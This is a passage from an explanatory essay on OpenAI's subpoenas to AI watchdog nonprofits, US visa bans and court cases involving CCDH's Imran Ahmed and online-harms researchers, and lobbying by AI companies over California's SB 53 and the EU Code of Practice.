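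Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a standard part of litigation. He noted that Encode had filed a brief in the case against OpenAI's restructuring and argued that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether those funders owned stakes in competitors, according to The Decoder.

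OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out whether Musk, who was suing it, was also paying for a campaign against it, but that does not explain why it needed Encode's correspondence about a state bill. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the question of Musk's funding was relevant to the lawsuit. In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI seek some evidence about Musk's plans was reconsidering after seeing how much the company wanted. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

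The nonprofits appear to have given up very little. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and that it would not produce any documents. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had not responded. As of October 2025, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had not handed over everything OpenAI wanted. Musk lost the underlying case in May 2026. Fortune reported that the jury found he had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

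The subpoenas were still costly for small organisations. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, and Johnston was its only employee. Every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one said it was because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

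The subpoenas did not silence The Midas Project, which went on to make two allegations against OpenAI in 2026. It is harder to know whether the subpoenas discouraged anyone else, because there is no record when a group decides not to investigate OpenAI or a former employee decides not to talk to a watchdog.

### X's lawsuit and the American entry bans

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023, accusing it of improperly collecting data for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed.

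The US government then imposed visa bans in 2025 on CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four Europeans. It accused them of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation, according to *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* (Singh and Raymond, 2026). Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued to prevent his detention and deportation.

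On 8 September 2026 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's case. She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but concluded that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept an order protecting him from detention in force for five more business days so that he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate announced in *We will not be silenced* (2026) that it had asked her to extend that protection.

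Ahmed's earlier research and advocacy are a more plausible explanation for the ban than CCDH's count of Grok's images, which CCDH's statement highlights. The count cannot have caused the ban, because CCDH published it in January 2026, after the government had acted. Preska noted that the Secretary of State had relied on Ahmed's "lobbying and advocacy efforts".

Researchers have had more success against the general policy behind such bans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* describes a lawsuit filed in March 2026 that accuses the government of punishing non-citizens for their work on online harms. The complaint alleges that some researchers had cut back their work or withdrawn from public advocacy.

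On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the constitutional right to free speech, because people could reasonably fear for their immigration status "simply because they work in content moderation" (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). In November, at the researchers' request, the court clarified that the suspension also covered a disputed paragraph.

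The government objects partly to how an outside assessment can become a legal duty. A campaigner gives evidence to a European regulator, which may then fine an American company or pressure it to remove posts that are lawful in the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused some foreign officials of "flagrant censorship actions" against American companies and residents over whom they had no authority. Critics of this process can reasonably ask why unelected groups should influence what Americans read.

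The groups reply that research and advocacy are speech, and that the government is punishing them for it. This is the stronger argument against the bans. An American official can oppose the Digital Services Act, and negotiate with the EU over it, without deporting someone who supports it. Ahmed also has no power to order a platform to remove anything. Critics can still challenge the groups' methods and question their funding.

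### Lobbying over the same rules

AI companies and the groups that assess them try to influence the same laws. While SB 53 was under negotiation, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom's office proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined an international framework such as the EU's Code of Practice.

Kwon said OpenAI had offered comments for "harmonization with other standards". Calvin argued that the proposal could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Both descriptions are plausible. A company that follows two similar sets of rules has good reason to want one set of paperwork. But California cannot enforce a voluntary European code, and a private agreement with a federal agency would not give the public a framework to read. SB 53 contains no such general exemption, so OpenAI's request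 failed on this point.

Industry far outnumbered civil society in drafting Europe's Code of Practice, but outcomes measure influence better than attendance does. Rights groups got only part of what they wanted in the Code. Companies that wanted the AI Act paused got a delay for many high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models.

The technical standards were also late, so attributing the delay to companies' influence is no easier than attributing a success to a watchdog. A fair test would require the same standard of evidence for claims about companies' influence as for claims about campaigners' influence.

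Such a test requires access to what each side asked for. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's communications about SB 53. OpenAI's own letter to the governor's office became widely known because a former AI policy researcher posted it on X.
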